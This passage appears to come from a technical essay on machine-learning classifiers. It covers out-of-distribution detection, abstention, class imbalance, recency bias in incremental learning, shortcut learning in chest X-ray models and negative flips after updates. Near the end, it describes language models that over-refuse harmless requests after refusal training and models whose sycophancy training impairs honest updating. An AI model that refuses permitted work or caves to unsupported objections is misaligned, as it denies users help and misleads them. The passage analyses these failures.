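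The classifier then labels a hamster with a furry-body value of 0.8 and zeros elsewhere as "porcupine" with 97% probability, and gives "none" about 1%. It labels a bottle with a smooth-shape value of 0.8 as "none", also with 97% probability. An input with none of the three features gets 33% for each label. The classifier has learned that "none" means "looks like a cup or a skyscraper". The intended rule, "looks like neither a keyboard nor a porcupine", fits the training set equally well, but nothing in training favored it.

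The things outside a label set have no common appearance, so collecting examples of some of them as "everything else" does little to help a classifier recognize the rest. A developer could add examples of hamsters, which would probably help with mice as well but would do nothing for calculators, which look like keyboards. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* reports that detectors trained on labeled outliers tend to outperform others, but need complete and relevant examples. A developer might be able to collect those for a factory camera that sees the same few kinds of debris, but a camera on a car will keep encountering new kinds of object.

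In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of examples matters. They started with 2,597 ImageNet test images that earlier annotators could not match to any of the 1,000 classes. Using image searches and a language model, they identified 655 that clearly showed something else, from 522 different classes. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, which ImageNet labels as an electric ray.

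They tested eight vision-language models of the same general type as CLIP. To add a "none" category, the tester supplies extra labels for things outside ImageNet. The score is the share of an image's total similarity that goes to the ImageNet labels:

$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_{c} a(x, c)}{\sum_{c} a(x, c) + \sum_{m} a(x, m)}$$

Here $c$ runs over the ImageNet labels, $m$ runs over the extra ones, and $a$ is the exponential of 100 times the cosine similarity between image and label. The rows of the table differ only in their list of extra labels, except for the first row, which uses the best of seven scores that need no extra labels.

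| Extra labels | Average FPR@95 | Best model's FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 71.8% |
| 5,000 dictionary words unlike any ImageNet class | 74.6% | 68.9% |
| About 19,600 close relatives of ImageNet classes, suggested by a language model | 58.6% | 51.3% |
| Both lists | 58.8% | 51.2% |
| The 522 correct labels | 13.8% | 6.0% |

Thousands of unrelated words barely helped, because the images the models wrongly accept resemble ImageNet classes. Closely related words helped much more, but even with 19,600 of them, the best model accepted half of the new images. With the 522 correct labels, the same model accepted only 6%. The models' features could separate most of these images, but the testers lacked the right list of labels, which they could write only after identifying every image.

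### Gains from broader training and newer detectors

Detection has nonetheless improved a good deal. On five sets of unfamiliar images, *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) compared maximum softmax probability with Mahalanobis++, a version of Mahalanobis distance that first rescales every feature vector to the same length. For one modern ImageNet classifier, switching to Mahalanobis++ raised AUROC from 0.832 to 0.900 and cut FPR@95 from 60% to 40%, without retraining.

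Better features can help even more. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, used DINOv3, a family of image models pretrained without class labels, and left its weights unchanged. They measured each image's Mahalanobis distance from the average of all familiar images, ignoring their classes. With the largest model they tried, this distance separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 0.970. On two harder sets of near-OOD images, the average AUROC rose from 0.707 with the smallest model to 0.887 with the largest. A more elaborate detector scored 0.093 lower with the smallest model but only 0.005 lower with the largest, so the choice of detector mattered less as the features improved.

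This success does not contradict the argument about classifiers. DINOv3 did not learn its features by separating a short list of classes, so its training did not encourage it to ignore everything else. Li and colleagues concede that extensive pretraining generally improves detection. One reason, they point out, is that some of the best models in their comparison had trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the "new" test photographs came. As with CLIP's drawings, an input that is new to the classifier may resemble the data used to learn its features. An operator benefits either way, but should expect less help with inputs that the pretraining data also lack.

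Results still depend heavily on the test. Rozumnyi and colleagues tried 21 detectors on one strong ImageNet classifier and reported the best result for each set of unfamiliar images:

| Unfamiliar images | Lowest FPR@95 |
|---|---|
| Plants | 1.2% |
| NINCO (hand-checked new classes) | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% |
| SSB-hard (near OOD) | 33.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

The last set is unusually hard because the people who labeled ImageNet had already misjudged its images, so results on it probably overstate how often detectors miss ordinary new objects. But the testers chose the best detector for each set after seeing the results, which an operator cannot do.

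That choice is hard to make in advance. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on 56 copies of one network, each trained on ImageNet by a different recipe. No detector was best for all of them. Detection improved with the network's accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the standard recipe. Beyond that, it became slightly worse, apparently because some techniques that raise accuracy also bring the features of familiar and unfamiliar images closer together.

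Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found that on convolutional networks, energy and the largest raw score did best on near-OOD images, while scores based on feature geometry did better on more distant ones. Other scores did best on vision transformers. They also trained a predictor to pick good detectors for a network from measurements of its last layer's geometry. It learned from versions of one convolutional network and a record of which detectors had done best on OOD images. Given the same measurements of a second convolutional network, it picked a shortlist of good detectors without any OOD examples for that network. It worked much less well on other kinds of model.

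Some apparent failures are mistakes in the benchmark. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) found that one detector had an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents because a supposedly new class, office memos, was in the training set. The detector had correctly scored memos as familiar. After Balachandran removed them and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

Even on clean tests, detectors that had seen only familiar text did worse than a linear classifier given labeled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar text. On posts about Mac hardware, for example, the detectors had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.60, while the classifier reached 0.882. The model contained much of the information needed to detect unfamiliar text, but the familiar examples didn't indicate where to find it.

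### When detection is learnable

Could a better method close this gap? Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extended version of a 2022 paper, worked out when any method could succeed. They consider a set of possible situations, each of which pairs a training distribution with a distribution of new inputs. An algorithm sees $n$ training examples $S$ and nothing from the new distribution. Detection is learnable if some algorithm $A$ gets arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error in every situation $D$ as $n$ grows:

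$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[R_D\big(A(S)\big) - \inf_{h \in H} R_D(h)\Big] \le \epsilon(n), \qquad \epsilon(n) \to 0$$

$R_D(h)$ is the average loss of classifier $h$, counting both wrong labels on familiar inputs and failures to flag new ones, and $H$ is the set of classifiers the algorithm can choose from.

Provably, no algorithm can learn to detect inputs that fit no label if every situation is possible, because these inputs can overlap with ones that do fit a label. Suppose that some values of x can come from either kind of input. Accepting these values causes fewer mistakes when inputs that fit no label are rare, but flagging them causes fewer when such inputs are common. The training examples are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can make the right choice in both.

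The second result is that detection can be impossible even if the source of familiar inputs and the source of new ones never produce the same input. A finite training set leaves gaps between its examples, and a gap may contain either familiar inputs that the sample happened to miss or inputs from a new class. Whether an algorithm accepts or flags inputs in the gap, it will be wrong in one of these cases. The proof assumes that the available classifiers have a finite VC dimension, as networks of a fixed size normally do, that they can accept infinitely many inputs, and that for each input, at least one classifier would flag it.

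Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection is learnable. It is learnable if only finitely many inputs are possible and the classifiers are flexible enough. Only finitely many digital images of a given size are possible, but there are about $10^{7398}$ possible color images of 32 by 32 pixels, so the guarantee has no practical value for images. If there are only finitely many possible training distributions, detection is learnable exactly when, for each of them, one classifier can be nearly optimal both on familiar inputs and on every new distribution that might accompany them. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect a single detector to work everywhere.

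*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthens the second impossibility result, disproving a conjecture of Fang and colleagues. It shows that the result holds for any set of classifiers, even if the number of examples needed can differ from one situation to the next. The paper also proves that detection becomes learnable if new inputs always lie more than some known distance τ from all possible familiar ones. A detector can then accept any input within τ of a training example and flag everything else. This method never accepts a new input, and its false alarms become rarer as the examples fill in the familiar region.

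The number of examples needed to cover the familiar region depends on its number of dimensions. A handful of well-placed examples can cover a line ten times as long as τ, but covering a 30-dimensional cube of that width takes more than $10^{30}$. A detector that compares raw pixels therefore can't work this way. It needs a small number of features in which familiar inputs cluster tightly and new ones lie far from them. Broad pretraining seems to supply such features more reliably for distant classes than for near ones.

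### What abstention costs

A detector that flags the right inputs is still useful only if someone can deal with them. The difficulty is that abstention also catches familiar inputs that are merely hard. In the two-class example, every input is an A or a B, and an operator can avoid mistakes by abstaining whenever confidence is low:

| Abstain if confidence is below | Inputs passed on | Mistakes among the rest |
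|---|---|---|
| Never abstain | 0% | 15.9% |
| 0.8 | 33% | 6.8% |
| 0.9 | 52% | 3.7% |
| 0.95 | 67% | 2.1% |

With a threshold of 0.9, a person has to look at more than half of the inputs, and the classifier would have labeled about 73% of those correctly.

If a mistake has a loss of 1 and passing an input to a person has a loss of $c$, the average loss is lowest when the system abstains whenever its confidence is below $1 - c$. For $c = 0.2$, the threshold is 0.8, and abstaining reduces the average loss from 0.159 to 0.112. With two labels, abstaining never reduces the average loss if $c$ is above 0.5. This assumes that the person always gets the answer right. At any of these thresholds, the classifier still labels an unfamiliar input at $x = 10$, because its confidence there is almost complete.

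When new classes are rare, most flagged inputs are familiar. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 inputs belong to new classes, and the operator uses the FPR@95 threshold, which lets 95% of familiar inputs pass. The detector then wrongly flags the other 5% of the 99,000 familiar inputs, or 4,950. If the FPR@95 is 60%, meaning that 60% of new inputs also pass, the detector flags 400 new inputs, so only 7% of the flagged inputs are new. Even if it caught all 1,000, that share would be only 17%. A stricter threshold would catch more new inputs but also send more familiar ones to the reviewer.

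With a confidence-based score, these false alarms are mostly ambiguous inputs, such as Li and colleagues' photographs with several correct labels. Reviewing them is of some use because the classifier is more likely to be wrong about them. However, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that simple probability-based scores were the best at detecting ordinary mistakes, while other scores were usually better at detecting new classes. An operator who wants to detect both may need two detectors, each with its own threshold and false alarms.

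Abstention is also the wrong response to many covariate shifts. If a clinic buys a new scanner, a detector that flags every image from it protects patients from the classifier's mistakes but makes the classifier useless for that scanner. Li and colleagues recommend deciding first whether to label such inputs correctly or reject them, because training for one can harm the other, as outlier exposure did.

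Some systems can use a second model to abstain with little computation. Barkley and colleagues placed a detector inside a small language model so that it could reject or reroute a request before the model began to answer. The check took about 5 milliseconds on a single graphics card. In their demonstration, they set the threshold at the 99th percentile of familiar requests, which means rejecting about 1% of the requests the model was meant to handle.

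People who review the flagged inputs make mistakes too. In the ImageNet project that Rozumnyi and colleagues built on, annotators had marked 474 images as belonging to no ImageNet class. New annotators with more evidence found that 197 of these images did contain an object from the list, and they could not decide on another 72.

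## How added examples change the other categories

When operators find that a classifier mislabels some kind of input, they usually collect examples of it, have people label them, add them to the training set and retrain. This often works. It worked when Mayilvahanan and colleagues added drawings and other renditions to CLIP's training set, but conditions were favorable because they added millions of images similar to the test images and kept most of the training photographs.

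Adding examples, however many, cannot fix mistakes caused by overlap between the classes, as in the two-class example. If the operator adds more Bs because the classifier is missing them, it will miss fewer Bs only by labeling more As "B".

### More examples of one class

Suppose the operator adds Bs until the training set has ten for every A, and leaves the As as they were. In the new training set, the probability of B is

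$$P_{\text{train}}(B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(2x + \ln 10)}}$$

The extra term, ln 10 or about 2.3, favors B at every value of x and moves the boundary from 0 to −1.15. The share of Bs labeled A falls from 15.9% to 1.6%, but the share of As labeled B rises from 15.9% to 56%. The classifier now gives B a probability of 0.91 for an input at x = 0, which resembles both classes equally.

If the two classes are still equally common in use, the overall error rate rises from 15.9% to 28.8%. The operator may think it has fallen, because a test set held out from the enlarged collection also has ten Bs for every A, and the new rule's error rate on that mix is only 6.5%.

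The operator could have produced the same rule without new data by lowering the threshold for B from 0.5 to 1/11. That threshold is best if a missed B does ten times as much harm as a false alarm. Adding the Bs has the same effect as deciding that a missed B is ten times as harmful, though the operator may never have compared the two harms.

With more than two labels, a classifier that favors one class assigns it inputs from all the others. If dogs became ten times as common in the training set and the classifier learned the new class proportions exactly, the chicken image's dog score would rise from 0.3 to 2.6, above its chicken score of 2.2. The image's label would change from "chicken" with a probability of 0.69 to "dog" with a probability of 0.53, even though the number of chicken examples stayed the same.

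This effect is fairly easy to correct. The operator can subtract ln 10 from B's score after training, or give each B example a tenth of the weight in the loss. The operator can also add ln 10 to B's score only during training. This offset accounts for the difference in the number of examples, so the weights only have to learn the remaining 2x, and the boundary returns to 0. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) note in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* that researchers have used such offsets for training sets in which some classes are much rarer than others.

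All of these corrections depend on knowing how common each class will be in use. They also assume that the added Bs are a fair sample of class B. If the operator adds only Bs that the old classifier missed, the mix of examples within the class also changes, and no single offset can undo that. If Bs have become ten times as common in use, −1.15 is the best boundary and the operator should leave the shift alone.

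### Updates that consist mostly of new examples

Class shares can become far more lopsided when an operator updates an existing classifier instead of training a new one on all the data. Operators do this because retraining is expensive, or because storage limits or privacy rules prevent them from keeping the old examples. A common compromise is replay, which mixes a few stored old examples into each update.

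The reason that updates favor new classes lies in the slope of the loss. For the last-layer weights $w_k$ of class k, it is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_k} = \big(p_k - \mathbf{1}[k = y]\big)\, f(x)$$

where $f(x)$ is the list of features and $\mathbf{1}[k = y]$ is 1 if k is the correct label and 0 otherwise. As Liang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *New Insights on Relieving Task-Recency Bias for Online Class Incremental Learning*, point out, the features of a typical network are never negative, because they come out of ReLUs. Every example of another class therefore lowers the weights of class k, or at best leaves them alone. Only examples of class k itself can raise them.

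Suppose an update contains 98 images of new classes and two of an old class, herons. The network gives "heron" a probability of 0.05 on each new image and 0.90 on each heron. The downward push on the constant in the heron score is 98 × 0.05 = 4.9 and the upward push is 2 × 0.10 = 0.2, so the constant falls. It stops falling only when the average probability of "heron" over the update equals 2%, the herons' share of the images. Without any herons in the update, there is no upward push, and the constant keeps falling as long as training continues.

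This tendency to favor the classes of the latest update is called recency bias. Liang and colleagues measured it on CIFAR-100 with a store of 5,000 old images. The newest classes had larger average weights and higher average scores than the old ones, and the gap grew over successive updates.

In *Class-incremental learning*, a survey with its own experiments, Masana, Liu and colleagues (2020) split the 100 classes into ten groups and trained a network on one group after another. After the first group, the network correctly labeled 80.7% of test images from that group's ten classes. The table gives its accuracy on all 100 classes after the last group.

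| Examples in each update | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| New classes only | 7.9% |
| New classes only, with the old classes' last-layer weights frozen | 10.1% |
| New classes and 2,000 stored images in total | 37.9% |

An accuracy of 7.9% is about what a network would get if it correctly labeled four fifths of the examples from the last ten classes and mislabeled everything else. The survey's breakdown of the errors fits this, since most of the wrong answers were classes from the last update.

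The network retained some of what it had learned about the older classes. When Masana and colleagues gave the network with frozen weights the group of ten classes an image came from, its accuracy rose from 10.1% to 38.3%. The gain was larger with learning without forgetting, a method that adds a loss term to keep the network's outputs for the old labels close to those of its previous version. That network's accuracy rose from 30.2% to 76.6% when it was given the group. It could still distinguish classes within a group, but it could not compare labels across groups because it had never trained on two groups together.

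Replay helps with this because it puts old and new classes in the same update. Storing more images helps more, with diminishing returns. For one replay method, going from 10 to 20 stored images per class added 6.2 percentage points, and going from 20 to 40 added 4.8. When 160 of the 500 training images per class were stored, the better methods performed nearly as well as a network trained on all the images.

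Some methods correct the remaining bias directly. In a test with five updates of 20 classes each and 2,000 stored images, plain replay reached 40.9% accuracy. Adding a short round of training on equal numbers of images from every class raised this to 47.6%, though some recency bias remained, and such training can fit the network too closely to the few stored images. Another method, which rescaled the new classes' scores using a small set of held-back examples, reached 45.7% even though it overcorrected and favored the older classes, so a method can raise accuracy without removing bias. When successive updates covered very different subjects, such as flowers, birds and aircraft, no correction was clearly better than plain replay.

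Old classes often reappear in new training data without deliberate replay, as common defects do in factory inspection. In *Incremental Learning with Repetition via Pseudo-Feature Projection*, Tscheschner, Veas and Masana (2025) tested this with a network that learned 50 classes and then went through 99 small updates, in which each of 100 classes had a 15% chance of appearing. When every update adjusted the weights of all classes, accuracy collapsed, and it fell further for classes that had been absent longer. Freezing the last-layer weights of the classes absent from an update removed much of this bias. With freezing, accuracy over the whole sequence averaged 36.2% for plain updating and 49.3% for a method that also protected weights important to earlier classes. Training on all the data so far averaged 69.8%.

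Freezing helped far more here than in the survey, where it raised accuracy only from 7.9% to 10.1%, probably because the survey's old classes never reappeared in training. Freezing keeps retraining from weakening an absent class, but it doesn't teach the network how that class differs from the new ones.

Recency bias can also arise in classifiers that have no last-layer weights to correct. In *Task-recency bias strikes back*, Rypeść, Trzciński and colleagues (2024) studied methods that store each class as a bell curve in feature space and assign an input to the nearest one by Mahalanobis distance. The network's features became richer with each update, so the older classes' curves had almost no width in many directions. Mahalanobis distance magnifies differences in directions where a curve is narrow, so inputs seemed much too far from the older classes and were assigned to recent ones. Rypeść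 and colleagues added a loss term that keeps the features spread over all directions, and they also updated the stored curves after each step. On an ImageNet subset, their method was 3.7 percentage points more accurate than the best earlier one after ten updates and 6.8 points more accurate after twenty.

### Examples from a new source

Retraining from scratch on all the old and new examples avoids recency bias. But the new examples often come from a different place, and the classifier can then use signs of where an example came from as a shortcut to its label. Zech and colleagues showed this for pneumonia classifiers trained on data from two hospital systems. *When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) investigated how often it happens.

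They used four public collections of chest X-rays, with 100,000 to 243,000 images each, and nine labels, including pneumonia, an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs. For each label, they trained one network on X-rays from one hospital and another on the same X-rays plus those from a second hospital. They tested both networks on X-rays from both hospitals. They divided the patients into four groups, those with and without the condition at each hospital, and measured worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the network did worst. An average can hide a failure on a small group, such as the sick patients at one hospital.

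The added X-rays came from one of the two hospitals in the test, which should be close to ideal for adding data. Even so, worst-group accuracy fell in 47 of 108 comparisons, or 43%. When Compton and colleagues included the second hospital's X-rays without increasing the total number, it fell in 51% of comparisons.

They propose that this happens because conditions are more common at some hospitals than at others. In the MIMIC collection, 6.82% of X-rays are labeled pneumonia, compared with 1.31% in the NIH collection. Suppose an NIH patient's X-ray shows signs that are 15 times as likely with pneumonia as without it. A classifier trained only on MIMIC would start from the 6.82% rate and give pneumonia a probability of 52%. After the NIH X-rays are added to the training set, a classifier that can recognize the hospital would start from 1.31% and arrive at 17%, so adding data from the patient's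 own hospital causes it to miss the pneumonia.

Using the hospital in this way raises average accuracy as long as each hospital's pneumonia rate stays the same, but it lowers accuracy for patients who are unusual for their hospital, such as the few with pneumonia at NIH.

Networks can easily recognize which hospital an X-ray came from. A simple classifier given only the features from the disease networks could tell any two of the hospitals apart almost perfectly, including hospitals not in the training data. A network trained to name the hospital from an 8-by-8-pixel square at the center of the X-ray was right 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among the four hospitals.

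A shift in class shares could lower worst-group accuracy even without a shortcut. A classifier that could not tell MIMIC from NIH would start from their pooled rate of 5.1% and give the same X-ray a probability of 44%, so it would miss such patients at both hospitals. A hospital shortcut, by contrast, should raise accuracy on sick patients where the condition is common and on healthy patients where it is rare, and lower it for the other two groups. Compton and colleagues found that pattern in 37 of the 47 cases where worst-group accuracy fell, which is good evidence for the shortcut in most of those cases, although changed class shares may have contributed.

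The obvious remedy is to discard X-rays of healthy patients from one hospital until the condition is equally common at both. The table shows the share of comparisons in which classifiers trained on X-rays from two hospitals did worse than those trained on X-rays from one.

| Training data from two hospitals | Worst-group accuracy fell |
|---|---|
| All X-rays | 43% |
| Same total as for one hospital | 51% |
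| Balanced | 27% |
| Balanced, same total as for one hospital | 16% |

Balancing clearly helps, and the last row suggests that much of the remaining harm comes from discarding X-rays. Of the 47 cases where adding the second hospital had done harm, balancing improved 45, but only 33 of those ended up better than training on one hospital. Where adding the second hospital had already helped, balancing made results worse in 26 of 61 cases. Balancing also removes the link between hospital and disease only across the training set as a whole, so the two can still be linked among X-rays that look alike.

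These networks had a median worst-group accuracy of 36% for an enlarged heart and only 16% for pneumonia, so even the better training sets left most of the worst-off group mislabeled. Adding a hospital's data nearly always helped with enlarged hearts but often hurt with pneumonia. Compton and colleagues suggest that a network relies less on the hospital when the condition itself is easy to see.

A new source may introduce shortcuts, and it may also be too different to be useful. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) used patients' records to predict deaths in intensive care at 12 American hospitals. Adding records from hospital 443 to a simple model's training data raised the AUC at a second hospital by 0.08 and lowered it at a third by 0.01.

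A rough way to choose sources in advance is to train a classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart, much like the one that estimates the distance in Ben-David and colleagues' bound. This measure's correlation with the change in performance between hospitals was only −0.30, but differences in patients' age, race and sex did not predict which hospitals would help one another. Training on hospital 199's own records gave an AUC of 0.842. Adding records from the three most similar hospitals raised it to 0.855, while adding those from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826 despite the larger training set.

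A higher AUC did not always mean better results for every group of patients. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised worst-group accuracy at hospital 443 from 58% to 83%, but at hospital 199 it fell from 75% to 50%, although overall AUC improved. Shen and colleagues attribute this to small samples, and with 400 test patients per hospital, some groups must have been tiny.

### One shortcut in place of another

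An operator who knows about a shortcut can add examples that contradict it, such as cows on beaches. But most photographs contain several cues that correlate with the label, and reducing a classifier's reliance on one can increase its reliance on another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced a data set called UrbanCars to measure this. Each picture shows a car on a background with another object beside it. The classifier has to label the car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck.

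In the training set, 95% of urban cars have an urban background, such as an alley, and 95% have an urban object beside them, such as a fire hydrant. The same percentages of country cars have country backgrounds and country objects, such as cows. The background and object are independent given the type of car, so both match the car in 90.25% of pictures, exactly one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%.

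The table shows accuracy on the usual mix of pictures and how many percentage points it changes when a cue does not match. "Balanced" means the training set has equal numbers of matching and non-matching pictures for the cue.

| Training | Usual mix | Background does not match | Object does not match | Neither matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Balanced by background | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
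| Balanced by object | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Balanced by both | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

Balancing by background worked as intended for backgrounds, but it roughly tripled the loss from a misleading object. Balancing by object roughly quadrupled the loss from a misleading background. The weight adjustments described earlier may explain these increases. Once the background no longer predicts the label, pictures the network had sorted by background have a high loss again, and relying more on the object is a quick way to lower it.

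Balancing by both cues fixed both problems but greatly reduced accuracy. Making every combination equally common means cutting each to the size of the rarest, which makes up 0.25% of each type of car. With four combinations, this removes about 99% of the training pictures. An operator with five known cues would have to balance 32 combinations, and doing so still wouldn't address cues that nobody had noticed.

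Li, Evtimov and colleagues instead create altered copies of the training pictures, for instance by swapping backgrounds, and train a separate last layer for each kind of alteration. Another small classifier estimates which kind of alteration a new picture shows and weights the last layers accordingly. The method kept 96.7% accuracy on the usual mix and lost only 5.9 points when neither cue matched. The developer still has to know which cues to alter.

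The same study found a real shortcut in ImageNet. Many training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle. When Li, Evtimov and colleagues put a similar watermark on all the test images, a standard network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the network labeled many of the other objects "carton". Versions of CLIP were also affected, but much less. One of the web collections used to train them also contains watermarked cartons.

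The evidence that one repair worsens another shortcut is much weaker on ImageNet than on UrbanCars. Training on images with altered textures increased the watermark's effect on carton accuracy from a gain of 30 percentage points to 36. That is a difference of three images, because ImageNet's standard test has 50 per class. Training on watermarked images reduced the overall drop in accuracy caused by the watermark from 25.4 points to 5.8 and barely changed the drops caused by texture and background. The UrbanCars results show that fixing one shortcut can greatly strengthen another when two cues are about equally useful, but not that every repair does this.

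Extra training data can also make a network rely less on one cue and more on another. Developers first trained one network on 3.6 billion Instagram images, then fitted only its last layer to ImageNet. It lost 20 points of accuracy on drawings and other renditions, compared with 50 for the same design trained on ImageNet alone. But it lost 10.4 points when backgrounds were misleading, compared with 5.4 for the ImageNet-only network. When the developers instead adjusted all of its weights on ImageNet, it lost only 4.4 points from misleading backgrounds, so the way a network is adapted matters as well as the data.

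### Right answers lost in an update

All these effects can hide behind a better average. If a class makes up 1% of inputs and its accuracy falls from 90% to 50%, overall accuracy drops by only 0.4 percentage points, and small gains elsewhere can easily cover that. A more direct check compares the old and new classifiers input by input. Researchers call an input a negative flip if the old version labeled it correctly and the new one does not, and a positive flip if the reverse is true. The change in the error rate is the difference between them:

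$$\text{change in error} = \text{negative flips} - \text{positive flips}$$

*Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) compares two updates that have the same net effect on ten inputs, but one makes the classifier wrong on one input it previously got right, and the other makes it wrong on three. The second update may cause much more trouble, because users learn which of a classifier's answers to trust, and other software may depend on those answers too.

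Ricci and colleagues added new classes to a network, retrained it on all the classes, and measured negative flips, which are images that the old network labeled correctly and the new one mislabeled. On CIFAR-100, the error rate on the original classes rose from 33.3% to 40.4%, a net change of 7.1 points. Negative flips came to 14.0 points, or about one in five of the images that the old network had labeled correctly. On ImageNet, the error rate rose by 2.9 points and negative flips came to 9.2 points.

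Some of these losses are unavoidable. If "wolf" joins a label set that already has "dog", the classifier will label some huskies as wolves. Ricci and colleagues also blame crowding, since adding classes leaves less room between neighboring ones. Crowding alone probably explains little on CIFAR-100, because their network has 512 features, enough to place 100 classes at almost right angles to one another. It is a more plausible cause on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

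Their remedy repurposes the kind of score offset that corrects for class shares. During training, they add a constant to the scores of all the new classes, so the network learns to compensate by scoring the old classes higher relative to the new ones. Removing the constant afterwards leaves the old classes with a larger margin. Used alone, the offset makes the network worse at the new classes, so the training also rewards it for matching the correct predictions of both the old network and a new one trained on all the classes without the offset. Negative flips fell from 14.0% to 9.3% on CIFAR-100 and from 9.2% to 6.1% on ImageNet, and the error rate over all classes was slightly lower than with ordinary retraining.

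Retraining flips some predictions even when the data stay the same, as the disagreements among D'Amour and colleagues' networks show. To measure the effect of the added examples, an operator should therefore also retrain on the old data alone and compare the number of flips. Averaging several networks' predictions reduces these random flips but requires running every network on every input.

The operator also needs enough test inputs for each class. If a class has only 30 inputs that the old version labeled correctly, and the new version also gets them all right, the true rate of negative flips could still be almost 10%. A collection of past successes, sorted by class and source, is therefore at least as useful for checking an update as a collection of past mistakes.

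Language models have the same problem. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of small open-weight models. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, one version of Alibaba's Qwen named the blue whale, which the test counts as correct, but its successor answered "howler monkey". The older models solved between 43 and 125 of 164 programming problems, and each successor failed 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved. These models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and answered without a separate reasoning phase, so the numbers are a poor guide to leading models. Each model also answered each question only once, so some of the changes may be due to chance.

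An operator who keeps the old model can send risky questions back to it if they can be recognized. Sheng and Lu tested several warning signs. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and code, the difference between the two versions' word probabilities was more often helpful. No sign was best for every update, and combining signs rarely improved on the best single one.

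### Training a model to decline

Refusal in a language model works much like a label, and training on examples of refusals can make the model decline harmless requests that the developer never meant to affect. This is called over-refusal. The class-share calculation gives one reason to expect it. If A stands for harmless requests and B for harmful ones, adding many more Bs makes the model refuse more of the As near the boundary. Shortcuts can also cause over-refusal. If nearly every training request that contains the word "kill" is one to refuse, the model may also refuse to explain how to kill a frozen program. The natural fix is to add harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, just as adding pictures of cows on beaches corrects a classifier that relies on grass.

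Training a model to say that it cannot answer can also make it decline questions it used to answer correctly, much as outlier exposure lowered accuracy on unusual pictures of familiar classes. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) treats these losses as negative flips. It starts with a model that has already learned to answer and trains it to decline as many unanswerable questions as possible, while limiting how many correct answers it loses. A developer could apply the same limit to refusals by keeping a set of harmless requests that the old model answered well, but this would protect only the kinds of request in the set.

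A similar conflict arises when developers train models not to give in to users. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes between abandoning a correct answer because the user objects without new information and correcting a wrong answer after the user supplies evidence. Training a model against the first can make the second less likely. Developers need to test for both, because a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score on a test of unsupported objections.

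## What repeated retraining does over time

An operator who corrects one kind of mistake often finds another, and retrains again. There is an argument that this process never finishes:

1. New kinds of input keep arriving.
2. A classifier learns only the distinctions that its training examples reward, so it will mislabel some of the new kinds.
3. Each update that corrects those mistakes can disturb other outputs.
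4. So there is always another mistake to correct, and some of the mistakes come from earlier corrections.

Each premise has a reasonable objection. New kinds of input may become so rare that they hardly matter, broad pretraining may already cover most of them, and operators can test an update before releasing it. The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because a classifier that needs updates forever could still keep improving.

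### How often new kinds arrive

The statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate the rate of new kinds in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If $N$ inputs have arrived so far and $N_1$ kinds have occurred exactly once, then

$$P(\text{next input is of an unseen kind}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}$$

If a million inputs include 5,000 that are the only ones of their kind, the chance that the next input is of a new kind is about 0.5%. If any one of the million had arrived last, it would have been new at that point only if no other input belonged to its kind, which is true of 5,000 of them. If all the inputs are independent draws from one distribution, their order makes no difference, so the next input has about the same chance of being new.

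How fast this chance falls depends on how many rare kinds there are. If there were only 1,000 kinds, all equally common, then after 10,000 inputs the chance that the next input was a new kind would be about 1 in 22,000. But many real collections, such as the words in a large body of text, have a long tail of rare items. Suppose the number of kinds seen so far grows with the square root of the number of inputs. In the example, the operator would then have seen 10,000 kinds in the first million inputs. At a million inputs a day, about 4,100 new kinds would arrive on the second day and about 500, roughly an eighth as many, on the hundredth. The daily number would keep falling, but new kinds would never stop arriving.

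The estimate assumes that the source stays the same, so it misses kinds that don't exist yet, such as next year's cars. It also counts unseen kinds rather than mistakes, and a classifier may well correctly label a new breed of dog "dog". People have to do the counting, because a classifier that labels hamsters "porcupine" can't be used to count how often hamsters have occurred. If people sort only a sample of 10,000 inputs, they will find a far higher share of one-off kinds than in the full million (5% under the square-root assumption).

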